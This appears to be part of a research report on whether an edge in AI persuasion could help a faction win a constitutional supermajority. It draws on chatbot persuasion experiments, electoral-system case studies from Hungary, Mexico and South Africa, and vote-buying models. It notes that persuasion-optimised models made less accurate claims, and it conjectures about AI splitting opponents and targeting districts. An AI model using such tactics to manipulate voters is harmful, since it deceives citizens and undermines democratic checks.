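### What one conversation does

In the largest of these tests, 76,977 British adults chatted with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*). Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model that argued for one side. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The effect is the difference between participants' average rating afterwards and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

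The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved people by 11.8 points. GPT-4.5 moved them by 10.5 and xAI's Grok 3 by 9.1. Conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, an American study by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. When the British researchers went back to people who had talked to GPT-4o a month earlier, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained.

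Telling models to supply information worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. The invented party's AI wrote different messages for every type of voter, and on this evidence most of that effort would have been wasted. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

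A faction's rivals might have to rely on human campaigners if they had no good AI. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared human persuaders with AI in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was a person or a machine. The human persuaders included world champion debaters, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

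| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary survey participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

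In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, typically ten months after the conversation. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

All of these models are now old. The British experiments of 2025 used the best models available that May, 19 months ago. The contest with experts ended in May 2026 and included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Developers have since released more capable models.

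### Why ten points is not ten percent of the vote

A ten-point shift means the average rating moved ten points on a scale of 0 to 100. It doesn't mean that ten in a hundred people changed sides, because a voter who goes from 10 to 20 still prefers the same candidate.

Suppose a party's supporters rate its rival between 0 and 50 on a 100-point scale, and switch their vote if their rating passes 50. If their ratings are spread evenly, a four-point shift towards the rival moves 8 percent of them past 50. If three-quarters of them are below 10 and the rest are spread evenly between 10 and 50, the same shift moves only 2.5 percent. An AI could therefore have the same average effect on ratings in two countries but win about three times as many votes in one as in the other.

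In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether AI chatbots could shift voters' support for candidates before real elections. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), they recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and randomly assigned each to a chatbot that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Czarnek told Polskie Radio that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris and likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump, roughly four times the effect of video adverts in earlier elections.

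Scientific American reports that the team repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections with about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland. Opposition voters there moved by about ten points. David Rand, a senior author, says in The Star's *Studies* (2025) that roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland, and about one in 25 in the United States, changed how they would vote if the election were held that day. Rand adds that stated intentions are different from actual votes, and that a third of the American effect remained after a month.

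The American result fits a country where most voters have firmly chosen a side. Lisa Argyle, the political scientist who led the study of interactive messages, told Science News that the bot makes people feel warmer towards the opposing candidate without changing their view of their own candidate (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

People seem more willing to change sides on policies than on candidates. In the contest with experts, 48 percent of those who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the human persuaders. The AI's lead over humans was also a little larger among people who knew less about the issue. A referendum on an obscure amendment resembles these conditions more than a presidential election does, at least until the parties tell their supporters how to vote. Persuasion may therefore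 help a faction more in ratifying an amendment than in winning seats.

### Getting supporters to act

A campaign can also gain votes by getting its own supporters to the polls. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could persuade people to take a similar action, signing a petition. The study recruited 14,779 British adults and used models including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each person talked to an AI that either urged them to sign a real petition or discussed a neutral topic. To count as having signed, people had to go to another website and enter their name and email address.

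The persuasive conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. These points measure the share of people who signed, unlike the points on the opinion scale. Giving information about the issue changed attitudes more than any other strategy but had the smallest effect on signing.

Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra petition signatures came mostly from people who already did. This would help a faction, since its own supporters are the most likely to answer its messages. Voting takes more effort than signing a petition, so the gain in turnout would presumably be smaller. But the result suggests that experiments measuring only opinion miss part of what AI could do for a campaign.

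### From conversations to votes

Nearly everyone in these experiments was paid to take part. A campaign has to find people who will talk to its AI. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tested how hard that is in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* by advertising a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offering people a dollar to use it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert, 73 (about one in 113) wrote at least two messages.

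Chen and colleagues found, in experiments with more than 10,000 people, that chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign videos. Support for the policy they tested rose by about 13 percentage points immediately after a conversation and was still 5 points higher about a month later. They estimate that an advert reaching 130 million American adults would lead to 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. This estimate is generous because it counts everyone who comes to support a policy as a vote won.

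One study puts the cost per vote at $48 to $74 for AI and $100 for ordinary adverts. However, it assumes that adverts have only 1 percent of their experimental effect in real life, the lowest of 12 experts' guesses, and makes no such reduction for the chatbot. With the median guess of 14 percent, adverts would cost about $7 per vote, so AI may well be more expensive.

Text messages get around part of the problem because the campaign can start the conversation. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that a growing number of campaigns in the 2026 American midterms used chatbots able to hold thousands of text conversations a day. Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who had drafted a proposal to block new data centres that local people don't want, used one. If even candidates who dislike AI adopt it, a lead in campaign tools may not last long. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages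 ahead of midterms?* (2026), some people in the text-messaging industry expect AI to bring a revolution, while others think political texts will stay limited and annoying.

The invented party starts with 45 percent of the vote, so 55 percent of voters support somebody else. Its gain is

55% × reach × switching × persistence × (1 − offset).

*Reach* is the share of the 55 percent of voters not already supporting the party who have a real conversation with its AI. *Switching* is the share of those reached who change sides at once, *persistence* is the share of that change that lasts until polling day, and *offset* is the share of the party's gain that rivals win back. If the rivals have equally good AI and equal reach, they win over the party's own 45 percent at the same rate, so the offset is 45/55, or 82 percent.

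| Invented case | Reach | Switching | Persistence | Offset | Gain in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adverts, rivals with equal AI | 1% | 10% | 40% | 82% | 0.004 |
| Adverts, no effective reply | 1% | 10% | 40% | 0% | 0.02 |
| Mass texting, no effective reply | 10% | 10% | 40% | 0% | 0.2 |
| Party controls a popular platform, no effective reply | 60% | 10% | 100% | 0% | 3.3 |
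| The same, with American rates of switching | 60% | 4% | 100% | 0% | 1.3 |
| The same platform reach and 10% switching, rivals with equal AI and reach | 60% | 10% | 100% | 82% | 0.6 |

The switching rates come from the election trials, and the 40 percent persistence comes from the British study of opinions. The other inputs are guesses, though the 1 percent figure is close to what Chen and colleagues achieved with adverts. To gain three points, the party would have to talk to more than half of its opponents' voters shortly before the election, without anyone answering it effectively.

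Reach makes the biggest difference in the table, and it has little to do with how capable the AI is. A party with an excellent chatbot that few people use would gain less than one with an ordinary chatbot that almost everyone uses.

### Could the effect grow?

Better models would be more persuasive, though perhaps by less than expected. In the 2025 British study, using ten times as much computing power to train a model was associated with a gain of 1.6 points, and the trend implied a gain of 3.2 points for a hundredfold increase. Changes in later training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by about three points.

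Rivals could copy some of this training. Hackenburg and colleagues took an open-weight model small enough for a laptop and added a second model, which picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. The small model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, about the same as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A rival with last year's AI could still answer instantly with a long list of facts, which gave AI its advantage over the debaters. So a faction's lead over a rival with somewhat worse AI would probably be much smaller than AI's lead over people.

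These trends come from models whose replies people could still roughly match by preparing well and typing faster. A future system might find a method of persuasion that no human has thought of, which could not be predicted by extrapolating from GPT-4o.

Repeated conversations might move voters further than a single one, and Hackenburg and colleagues list them as a subject for future research. If each conversation had the same effect and 40 percent of it survived each month, monthly conversations would build up to about 1.7 times the effect of one, and weekly conversations to about five times. These estimates are probably too high, since the most persuadable people would move first and the AI would run out of new arguments.

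The largest increase would come from control of a platform. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and a company that owned a popular one would not need to advertise to start conversations with voters. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that such a company could influence a contest even if both sides had equal access to its AI, by deciding which positions the AI will argue for. If the assistant campaigned openly, journalists would notice within a day and many users would leave. Occasional hints might go unnoticed but would presumably change fewer minds.

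A warning can also protect people. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies, with about 3,200 Americans in total, in which a warning before the conversation cut the AI's effect by a little under half. An opposition party could issue such a warning cheaply if it could still reach voters. People may need one, because participants in the contest with experts could hardly tell when their partner was making inaccurate claims.

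### If changing opinion becomes cheap

In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) models what rulers would do with public opinion if AI made it cheap to change. In the model, a ruling elite needs majority support for a policy and gains *H* when it gets its way. Moving public support by *x* costs *c*(*x*), and each further point costs more than the last. The elite will therefore pay to move opinion by at most Δ, where *c*(Δ) = *H*.

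An elite without rivals prefers an evenly divided public, because it may want a different policy next year and an even split lets it win a majority for either side with a little persuasion. In the model, such an elite never moves opinion away from an even split, and it moves opinion towards one faster as persuasion gets cheaper.

The result changes when two opposed elites take turns in office. An even split is now dangerous for the elite in power, because its rival can overturn the policy just as easily. It may instead push support to ½ + Δ, where reversing the policy would cost the rival more than it is worth. Kunievsky calls this a *semi-lock*. If *H* is 1 and shifting support by *x* costs *kx*², then Δ is 1/√*k*. With *k* = 100, a policy is safe from the rival once 60 percent of the public support it. With *k* = 25 it takes 70 percent, and with *k* below 4 even unanimous support is not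 safe. In Kunievsky's simulations, both elites go back to keeping the public divided when *k* is that low for each of them.

Both elites in the model have the same costs, but the calculation can be redone for a faction with better AI. If the faction's *k* is 10 and its rival's is 100, the faction can protect a policy by raising support to 60 percent, while the rival would have to reach 82 percent to protect one of its own.

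A two-thirds rule, which the model doesn't include, would help the faction further once it had won. If both an amendment and its repeal need two-thirds of the vote, and the faction has raised support to 67 percent, a rival who wants repeal has to lower it to 33 percent. With a *k* of 100, that would cost the rival about eleven times what the repeal is worth to it. So far, though, the experiments give little reason to think that anyone can move opinion that far cheaply.

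### How large a lead the evidence supports

A lead in persuasion would probably shift the vote by a fraction of a percentage point if voters can ignore the faction's AI. It might shift the vote by one to three points if the faction controlled a platform that most voters use and its rivals had no effective answer. Three points could reverse the result of a referendum as close as Australia's in 1951. But a party with 45 percent of the vote would still be far short of two-thirds after gaining three points, so it would need an electoral system that gave it a much larger share of seats than of votes, or one of the other channels.

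These estimates combine separate experiments, most of which compared people who had talked to a persuasive AI with people who had not. To measure a one-sided advantage, researchers would need to give AI to neither campaign in some districts, to one campaign in others, and to both in a third group. In a fourth group, both campaigns could have AI, but one side's model would be a year older. The campaigns would contact voters in the ordinary way for several weeks, so that people could ignore them, and the researchers would compare official results instead of survey answers.

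Such a study would need about 40,000 voters in each of two groups to detect a difference of one percentage point, and more if the researchers assign whole districts instead of individual voters. The study might also change the result of a real election. Choosing at random which side gets the AI in each district would make the effects roughly cancel out across the country, but the study could still change the result of a close race in a single district.

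## How few votes can produce a two-thirds majority of seats

A party that gains three percentage points of the vote gains about three points of the seats under proportional representation, but can gain nine in a system of single-member districts. The electoral system therefore makes a large difference to how close an advantage in persuading voters brings a faction to two-thirds of the seats.

### Why districts magnify a lead

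Suppose 55 percent of voters support the Blue party, the rest support Red, and the party with the most votes in each district wins its seat. Blue will usually win far more than 55 percent of the seats. An old demonstration, retold in *The life and work of Major Percy Alexander MacMahon* (2016), treats each district as a shovelful of marbles from a heap of blue and red ones. The odds that a single marble is blue are 11 to 9, but the odds that a shovelful has a blue majority are nearly 2 to 1.

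If 55 percent of voters support Blue and they live scattered at random, Blue wins a majority in about 67 percent of districts with 19 voters and in more than 99.9 percent of districts with 1,001 voters. Real districts contain tens of thousands of voters, so Blue would win every one if its supporters were scattered this way. Red wins seats only because its supporters tend to live near one another.

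Political scientists often summarise the relationship with the formula

s/(1 − s) = (v/(1 − v))^*k*,

where *s* is a party's share of the seats, *v* is its share of the vote between the two parties, and *k* measures how strongly the system magnifies a lead. A proportional system has a *k* of 1. The classic value for single-member districts is 3, known as the *cube law*. With two-thirds of the seats, the left side equals 2, so

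v = 2^(1/*k*) / (1 + 2^(1/*k*)).

*Effect of Electoral Seat Bias on Political Polarization* (2026) uses a version for several parties, in which a party's seat share is its vote share raised to the power *k*, divided by the sum of all parties' vote shares, each raised to the power *k*. The last column below shows the results for a party facing two equally large opponents.

| *k* | Vote needed for two-thirds of seats | Vote needed for three-quarters of seats | Vote needed for two-thirds against two equal opponents |
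| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 66.7% | 75.0% | 66.7% |
| 1.73 | 59.9% | 65.3% | 52.7% |
| 2 | 58.6% | 63.4% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 55.8% | 59.1% | 44.2% |

Under the cube law, raising the threshold from two-thirds to three-quarters of seats would require a party to win another 3.3 percentage points of the vote, whereas keeping the two-thirds threshold and making seats proportional would require another 10.9. A country could therefore protect itself better against capture by changing how it elects its parliament than by raising the threshold.

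Sources disagree on the value of *k*. MacMahon's biography says the cube law doesn't work very well in practice and that the square root of three, about 1.73, fits recent elections better. *Seat Allocation and Seat Bias under the Jefferson–D'Hondt Method* (2018) cites a game-theoretic argument for 2. *Multi-district preference modelling* (2017) explains that for a party with about half the vote, each extra percentage point of the vote brings roughly *k* extra percentage points of the seats. If *k* is 3, a party that goes from 53 to 56 percent of the vote goes from 59 to 67 percent of the seats. A three-point gain, the largest that the persuasion experiments made plausible, could then bring a party two-thirds of the seats, but only if it already had a majority of the votes.

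### Five supermajorities in Hungary

Five Hungarian elections in a row have given the winner a two-thirds majority of seats with less than 55 percent of the vote.

| Election | Winner | Share of list vote | Seats | Share of seats | Seats beyond two-thirds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | Fidesz | 52.7% | 263 of 386 | 68.1% | 5 |
| 2014 | Fidesz | 44.9% | 133 of 199 | 66.8% | 0 |
| 2018 | Fidesz | 49.3% | 133 of 199 | 66.8% | 0 |
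| 2022 | Fidesz | 54.1% | 135 of 199 | 67.8% | 2 |
| 2026 | Tisza | 53.2% | 141 of 199 | 70.9% | 8 |

Tisza won 53.18 percent of the list vote in the final count in 2026, according to CGTN (2026). In 2014 and 2018 Fidesz won exactly the number of seats it needed for a two-thirds majority. It lost that majority in February 2015, when an independent won a by-election in Veszprém. In 2016 an amendment on the resettlement of migrants failed with 131 votes in favor.

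The 2010 election used an older system. Since 2014, Hungarians have elected 106 members in single-member districts and 93 from national party lists. ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026), by the election observers of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, calls the list seats partially compensatory. Many countries with mixed systems use list seats to compensate parties that lose in the districts, but Hungary also compensates the winners.

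Suppose the candidates in a district get 30,000, 20,000 and 5,000 votes. The two losing parties add their 20,000 and 5,000 votes to their national list totals. The winner needed only 20,001 votes to win the seat, so the winner's party adds the other 9,999 to its list total. The 93 list seats are then allocated according to these totals.

Fidesz introduced the compensation for winners, which helped Tisza in 2026. A rough calculation from the national totals suggests that Tisza would have won 39 list seats without it, instead of 45. With its 96 districts, Tisza would then have had 135 seats, only two more than a two-thirds majority requires. Political Capital (2026), in a report with five other Hungarian civil-society groups, cites Tisza's small lead in list seats, 45 to 42, as a sign that the system favoured Fidesz. But the lead was probably small mostly because Fidesz lost in 96 districts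 and could therefore add nearly all its district votes to its list.

A divided opposition also helps the winner. In 2014 Fidesz won 96 of the 106 districts with 45 percent of the list vote, because a left-wing alliance and the far-right Jobbik ran against each other almost everywhere. In 2022 six opposition parties agreed on one candidate per district, but Fidesz was about 20 points ahead and still won 87 districts. In 2026 several small parties stood aside to avoid taking votes from Tisza, although this cost them state funding. Only five parties fielded a national list, the fewest since 1990.

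Tisza's voters were also better distributed for winning districts. The opposition of 2022 won 17 of Budapest's 18 districts but only two elsewhere. In 2026 Fidesz had no stronghold of that size and won 10 districts. Fitting the formula to the two largest lists gives a *k* of about 1.9 in 2022 and 3.1 in 2026, under almost the same rules.

A party that expects to stay ahead has reason to favour an electoral system that magnifies leads. In 2024 the Fidesz majority redrew more than a third of the districts. Population changes had made some redrawing necessary, but many people told ODIHR that the new boundaries favoured Fidesz. Two years later Tisza won 96 districts under those boundaries. A faction with a lasting AI advantage could rely on such a system with much less risk that a rival would benefit from it.

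### Mexico's eight-point cap

Voters fill 300 of the 500 seats in Mexico's lower house in districts and 200 from party lists. Under the constitution, a party's share of the seats may not exceed its share of the vote by more than eight points, unless it does so through district victories alone. In 2024 the governing coalition of Morena, the Greens (PVEM) and the Labor Party (PT) nevertheless won 364 seats, 30 more than a two-thirds majority requires.

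Mexico News Daily's *INE calculates Morena coalition will have supermajority in the lower house* explains that the electoral authority, INE, applied the cap to each party separately, as it had after the 2012, 2015 and 2018 elections. The coalition's members had agreed in advance which party each joint candidate would belong to, so its district victories counted towards three caps instead of one. The figures below combine that allocation with the vote totals in López-Dóriga's *Reparto de Diputados Federales por Representación Proporcional* (2024).

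| | Share of vote used for allocation | Share of seats | Seat bonus in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morena | 43.6% | 47.2% | 3.6 |
| PVEM | 9.0% | 15.4% | 6.4 |
| PT | 5.8% | 10.2% | 4.4 |
| Coalition | 58.4% | 72.8% | 14.4 |

Each party stayed under the eight-point cap, but together they exceeded it by more than six points. Applying the cap to the coalition as a whole would have limited it to 66.4 percent of the seats, or 332 members, two fewer than an amendment needs.

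The allocation formula leaves out spoiled ballots and votes for independents or for parties with less than 3 percent of the valid vote. The coalition's share of all ballots was 54.7 percent, which is why critics said it had won 73 percent of the seats with 55 percent of the vote. The political scientist José Antonio Crespo argued that the constitution uses the word "party" for any political force, including a coalition.

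INE confirmed the 364 seats after a long debate (Ore and O'Boyle, 2024, *Mexico electoral authority ratifies ruling coalition's lower house supermajority*). The federal electoral tribunal upheld the decision by four votes to one (de Santiago Freda, 2024, *TEPJF valida supermayoría a Morena y aliados en la Cámara de Diputados*). It found that no constitutional rule obliged Congress to extend the cap to coalitions, according to a summary of the judgment (TEPJF, 2024). The coalition still needed a few more votes in the Senate.

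A faction looking for constitutional loopholes would want to find rules like this one, which Mexican party lawyers found long before 2024 without advanced AI.

### South Africa's extra senators

The governments of Hungary and Mexico won their supermajorities at elections. South Africa's government created one by ordinary law.

South Africa's 1910 constitution protected the right of Coloured men (the official term for men of mixed descent) in the Cape Province to vote on the same roll as white men. Parliament could take it away only by a two-thirds vote of both houses sitting together. The National Party came to power in 1948 on a programme of apartheid and wanted these voters off the roll. Only about 40,000 of them were left, according to the journalist Stanley Uys in *The Senate Farce*, but they could decide several Cape seats.

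The government first passed the change in 1951 by simple majorities instead of the required two-thirds, and the highest court struck it down. It then made Parliament a court with power to overrule the judges, but the judges struck that down too. After winning the 1953 election, the government spent a year trying to persuade opposition members to support the change, but too few agreed.

In 1955 the government of a new prime minister, J. G. Strijdom, enlarged the Senate from 48 members to 89. It could do this because an ordinary majority in each house was enough to change the Senate's size and the way its members were chosen. Each province had previously elected eight senators by proportional representation. Under the new rules, the larger provinces got more senators, and the majority party in each province's electoral college took all of that province's seats. The government also doubled the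 number of senators it appointed itself. Papers Past's *Upper House in Africa* (1955), a newspaper report from the week the government introduced the bill, described the expected result.

| | Old Senate | New Senate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government members of the lower house | 94 of 159 | 94 of 159 |
| Government senators | 30 of 48 | 77 of 89 |
| Government votes in a joint sitting | 124 of 207 | 171 of 248 |
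| Votes needed | 138 | 166 |
| Result | 14 short | 5 to spare |

Strijdom needed the extra seats as well as the new voting method. In a Senate of 48, the new method would have given the government 36 senators and left it eight votes short of two-thirds in a joint sitting.

Parliament removed the Coloured voters from the common roll in 1956. The highest court upheld the change because Parliament had the power to reshape the Senate and its motive didn't matter. Uys wrote that four of the government's senators made no speeches in a session that lasted nearly six months.

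The National Party had won 49.5 percent of the votes cast in 1953, from an almost entirely white electorate, and it never won two-thirds in any election. A two-thirds rule protects very little if an ordinary majority can choose who votes on amendments, so the size of each chamber and the method of electing it need the same protection as the rest of the constitution. Hungary protects its district boundaries this way, but if Tisza had won fewer than 133 seats, it would have had to keep the map Fidesz drew.

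### What AI could add

Campaigns already do much of this with ordinary tools. American parties have drawn districts with mapping software for decades. In Wisconsin in 2018, Republicans won 63 of the 99 state assembly seats with about 45 percent of the vote, on a map that Republican aides had drawn with such software. (The figure slightly understates their support, because some Democrats ran unopposed.) Political Capital reports that during Hungary's 2026 campaign, the state lottery company put on free concerts in the closest districts, with performers who openly supported Fidesz. Turnout in Hungary rose most in districts where observers expected Tisza to do well, according to OSW's *Elections in Hungary*, which suggests that Tisza had mobilised people who used to stay at home.

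The Hungarian campaign also involved a great deal of AI, mostly in videos attacking opponents. Political Capital found that Fidesz politicians posted two to three times as much as Tisza's but got half as many interactions. It credits Tisza's victory partly to face-to-face campaigning across the country. Its member groups had long criticised Fidesz, but the result supports them at least in showing that flooding social media did not save the governing party.

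The rest of this subsection is conjecture. More capable AI might be most useful for helping a faction choose which districts to target. Suppose a faction with 120 seats in a chamber like Hungary's trails by two points in 18 districts, each with 57,000 votes. It would need about 1,150 more supporters to vote in each district, or some 20,000 in all, which is a third of one percent of the national vote. If it won all 18, it would lose about five list seats, because votes for its losing candidates there would no longer be added to its list. The net gain would be about 13 seats, which is what it needs for a two-thirds majority.

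The faction can target turnout this precisely only if it knows which districts will be close and which supporters might stay home. AI could improve these predictions and run the phone calls, texts and lifts to the polls. But there might not be 18 such districts, and opponents with good polling would see the same close races and send their own volunteers there.

*Drawing boundaries* could in theory reduce the required vote share further. A faction that won just over half the vote in two-thirds of the districts and none in the rest would need just over a third of the national vote. Nobody can draw such a map, since voters don't live in convenient places and a small swing against the faction would lose it every narrow district at once. An AI that predicted individual votes more accurately would let the mapmaker leave smaller margins. The faction would first need the power to redraw the map,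 which in Hungary takes a two-thirds vote in parliament.

*Splitting opponents* could be the most effective method. Under the cube law, a party with 45 percent of the vote wins 35 percent of the seats against one united opponent and 69 percent against two equal ones. No voter has to change their mind about the faction. Its AI would look for the issue that most divides its opponents and keep it in the news, or help a third candidate get on the ballot. Hungary had 23 national lists in 2018, and many people suspected that some were shams created to collect state campaign money. Opponents can respond by standing aside for one another, as they did in Hungary in 2026, but each party that does so gives up money and seats. A faction that could read their negotiations might easily disrupt them.

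### Proportional seats, or counting votes

A country could remove most of the seat bonus by allocating seats in proportion to votes. Under that system and Hungary's existing 5 percent threshold for entering parliament, Tisza's 2026 vote would have given it about 109 of 199 seats, and Fidesz's 2014 vote would have given it about 93, less than a majority. Neither party would have been close to the 133 seats needed for two-thirds, though voters might have behaved differently under other rules.

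With 109 seats, Tisza would have formed a government but needed Fidesz votes to change the constitution or any of the cardinal laws, which number around 60 according to PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026). If Hungary had always used such a system, Fidesz could not have passed those laws alone either. But adopting it after a faction has taken control would protect the rules that faction wrote, as raising the two-thirds threshold would.

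Proportional systems tend to produce more parties, while plurality voting tends to go with two. *A Formal Model of the Relationship between the Number of Parties* (2019) traces this observation to the political scientist Maurice Duverger. More parties give a faction more potential partners for an amendment. The faction would then need less help with organising for elections and more with coordinating a coalition. AI might be just as useful for that, but the faction would have to win over many more members of other parties.

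The other remedy keeps the districts but lets parliament amend the constitution only if the parties supporting the amendment together won two-thirds of the vote at the last election. In 2026 Tisza and the far-right Our Homeland, which won 5.6 percent, together won 58.8 percent, so Fidesz would have had a veto. Drafters of the rule would also have to decide what happens when a member leaves a party, and whether votes for parties that won no seats count towards the total. A referendum with a two-thirds requirement would count votes more directly, but the faction could use its AI to persuade voters.

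Either change would need the support of a party that benefits from the present rules. In Hungary it would take 133 votes in parliament, and only Tisza has that many. Under a proportional system, Tisza's 2026 vote would have given it 32 fewer seats.

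## What it costs to buy the missing votes

A faction that falls short of two-thirds at an election can still win over members who already hold seats. The party in the invented parliament of 200 won its last 14 votes this way, by offering data centres, a language law and a railway. The opposition made no counteroffers. If it had, the party would have had to offer more, and how much more depends on the amendment rule and on what the opposition could spend.

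### When a rival can buy votes back

*Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) models this contest as two rounds of offers. The side that wants change goes first. A rival who prefers the existing law sees those offers, then tries to buy back enough votes to block the change. Each legislator then takes the better offer. The first buyer often saves money by buying more votes than the rule requires.

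The simplest case is a parliament whose 200 members don't care about the amendment and side with the first buyer if the offers are equal. The rival will spend up to *W*. If the faction buys 134 votes, the rival has to win back only one, so the faction must pay each of the 134 members *W*. If it buys 135, the rival has to win back two, so *W*/2 each is enough. For *m* votes, the faction pays *mW*/(*m* − 133) in total.

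| Votes the faction buys | Votes the rival must win back | Price per vote | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 134 | 1 | *W* | 134*W* |
| 135 | 2 | *W*/2 | 67.5*W* |
| 150 | 17 | *W*/17 | 8.8*W* |
| 175 | 42 | *W*/42 | 4.2*W* |
| 200 | 67 | *W*/67 | 3.0*W* |

For *n* members and *q* required votes, buying every member costs *nW*/(*n* − *q* + 1), and no cheaper set of offers is safe from the rival. With 200 members and 134 required votes, any 67 members can block the change, so every group of 67 must cost the rival at least *W*. An average group of 67 receives 67/200 of what the faction spends, so the faction must spend at least 200*W*/67.

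The denominator, *n* − *q* + 1, is the size of the smallest blocking minority. In a large parliament, the faction therefore pays about 2*W* under majority rule, 3*W* under a two-thirds rule and 4*W* under a three-quarters rule. *Sequential Legislative Lobbying under Political Certainty* (Le Breton and Zaporozhets, 2008) extends the calculation to any voting rule and calls the multiple of *W* the *hurdle factor*.

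To buy the missing votes, a faction must outspend its opponents by a multiple that rises with the threshold. A higher threshold therefore protects very little if the opponents can spend very little. A faction with *R* times its opponents' budget can buy enough votes to meet any threshold up to about 1 − 1/*R*. Three times the budget is enough for two-thirds, and a hundred times is enough for 99 percent.

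Real factions start with members of their own, which lowers the price. If the party's 120 members are completely loyal, it can buy all 80 others for 80*W*/67, or about 1.2*W*. A three-quarters rule would raise that only to about 1.6*W*. But opponents usually dislike the amendment and want compensation for supporting it. If the rival has 100 to spend and each opponent wants 1 for voting yes, the faction's cheapest plan is to buy 49 of them, for about 185. If each wants 5, the cheapest plan is to buy only 29, for about 326, which produces a smaller majority.

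Second chambers and ratification also add to the price. The rival can concentrate its whole budget on whichever body is cheapest to turn, so the faction has to protect its majority in each one against the full *W*. For an American amendment, with each state treated as a single seller, the faction must spend about 2.98 times *W* in the House, 2.94 in the Senate and 3.85 in the states, for a total of nearly 10. A single large chamber would need a threshold of about 90 percent to be as expensive. *Bicameralism and Its Consequences for the Internal Organization of Legislatures* (Diermeier and Myerson 1999) points out that a chamber sharing power with another has an incentive to create obstacles of its own, because in the paper's model its members collect the higher price.

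The exact multiples depend on the rival moving last. Critics ask why two lobbies should take turns when both could approach legislators at the same time. Groseclose and Snyder reply that a majority for change often has to survive several sessions, during which opponents can counterattack. *Sequential legislative lobbying* (Le Breton, Sudhölter and Zaporozhets, 2012) summarises a different model, by Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky, in which the two sides can keep raising their offers. The advantage of moving second then disappears. Under majority rule, if the members lean neither way, a slightly larger budget is enough to win. Dekel and colleagues didn't analyse two-thirds rules, so their model gives no multiple to compare with 3.

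Fehrler and Schneider (2019), in *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, had people play the two lobbies while a computer cast the votes of seven legislators. The first buyers assembled oversized majorities and mostly reacted as the model predicted when the legislators' preferences or the rival's stake changed. The model's predictions of the number and size of the bribes were not very accurate, and the model did worse when both sides moved at once. The experiment supports the direction of the effect better than the figure of 3*W*.

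### Paying only for decisive votes

A buyer with no rival may be able to get the votes for almost nothing. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) illustrates this with a developer who wants to buy a green that three neighbours own together. The neighbours decide by majority vote, and each would lose an amount θ if the sale went through. The developer promises each neighbour slightly more than θ for a yes vote if that vote is decisive, and nothing otherwise.

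If the other two neighbours vote the same way, the third vote changes nothing. If they split, the third neighbour earns more by voting yes than they lose from the sale. Voting yes is therefore never worse than voting no and sometimes better, so all three vote yes. No single vote is then decisive, so the developer gets the land without paying any bribes.

The party with 120 seats could make the same promise to 15 opponents. If they all accepted, the amendment would pass with 135 votes and the party would owe nothing. Under a three-quarters rule, it would have to make 31 promises instead of 15 but would still owe nothing. Only a unanimity rule would prevent this, because every yes vote would then be decisive.

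The trick depends on conditions that real parliaments often don't meet. The buyer must be able to see how everyone voted, which a published roll call allows. Members must also believe a promise that no court would enforce and that might be ruinous to keep if the vote were close. Wealth makes the promise easier to believe, and Dal Bó finds that a buyer whom voters believe to be rich may pay less, the opposite of what happens in most markets.

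Members must also not mind being seen to vote yes. If a member loses η in reputation or support by voting yes, the developer has to spend the smaller of 3η and 2(η + θ). With η at 1 and θ at 10, the developer spends 3 rather than 22. The price depends on how much members fear their own voters, and barely on how much they hate the result. A government can reduce that fear by rewarding a member's district instead of the member, as the invented party did with its data centres.

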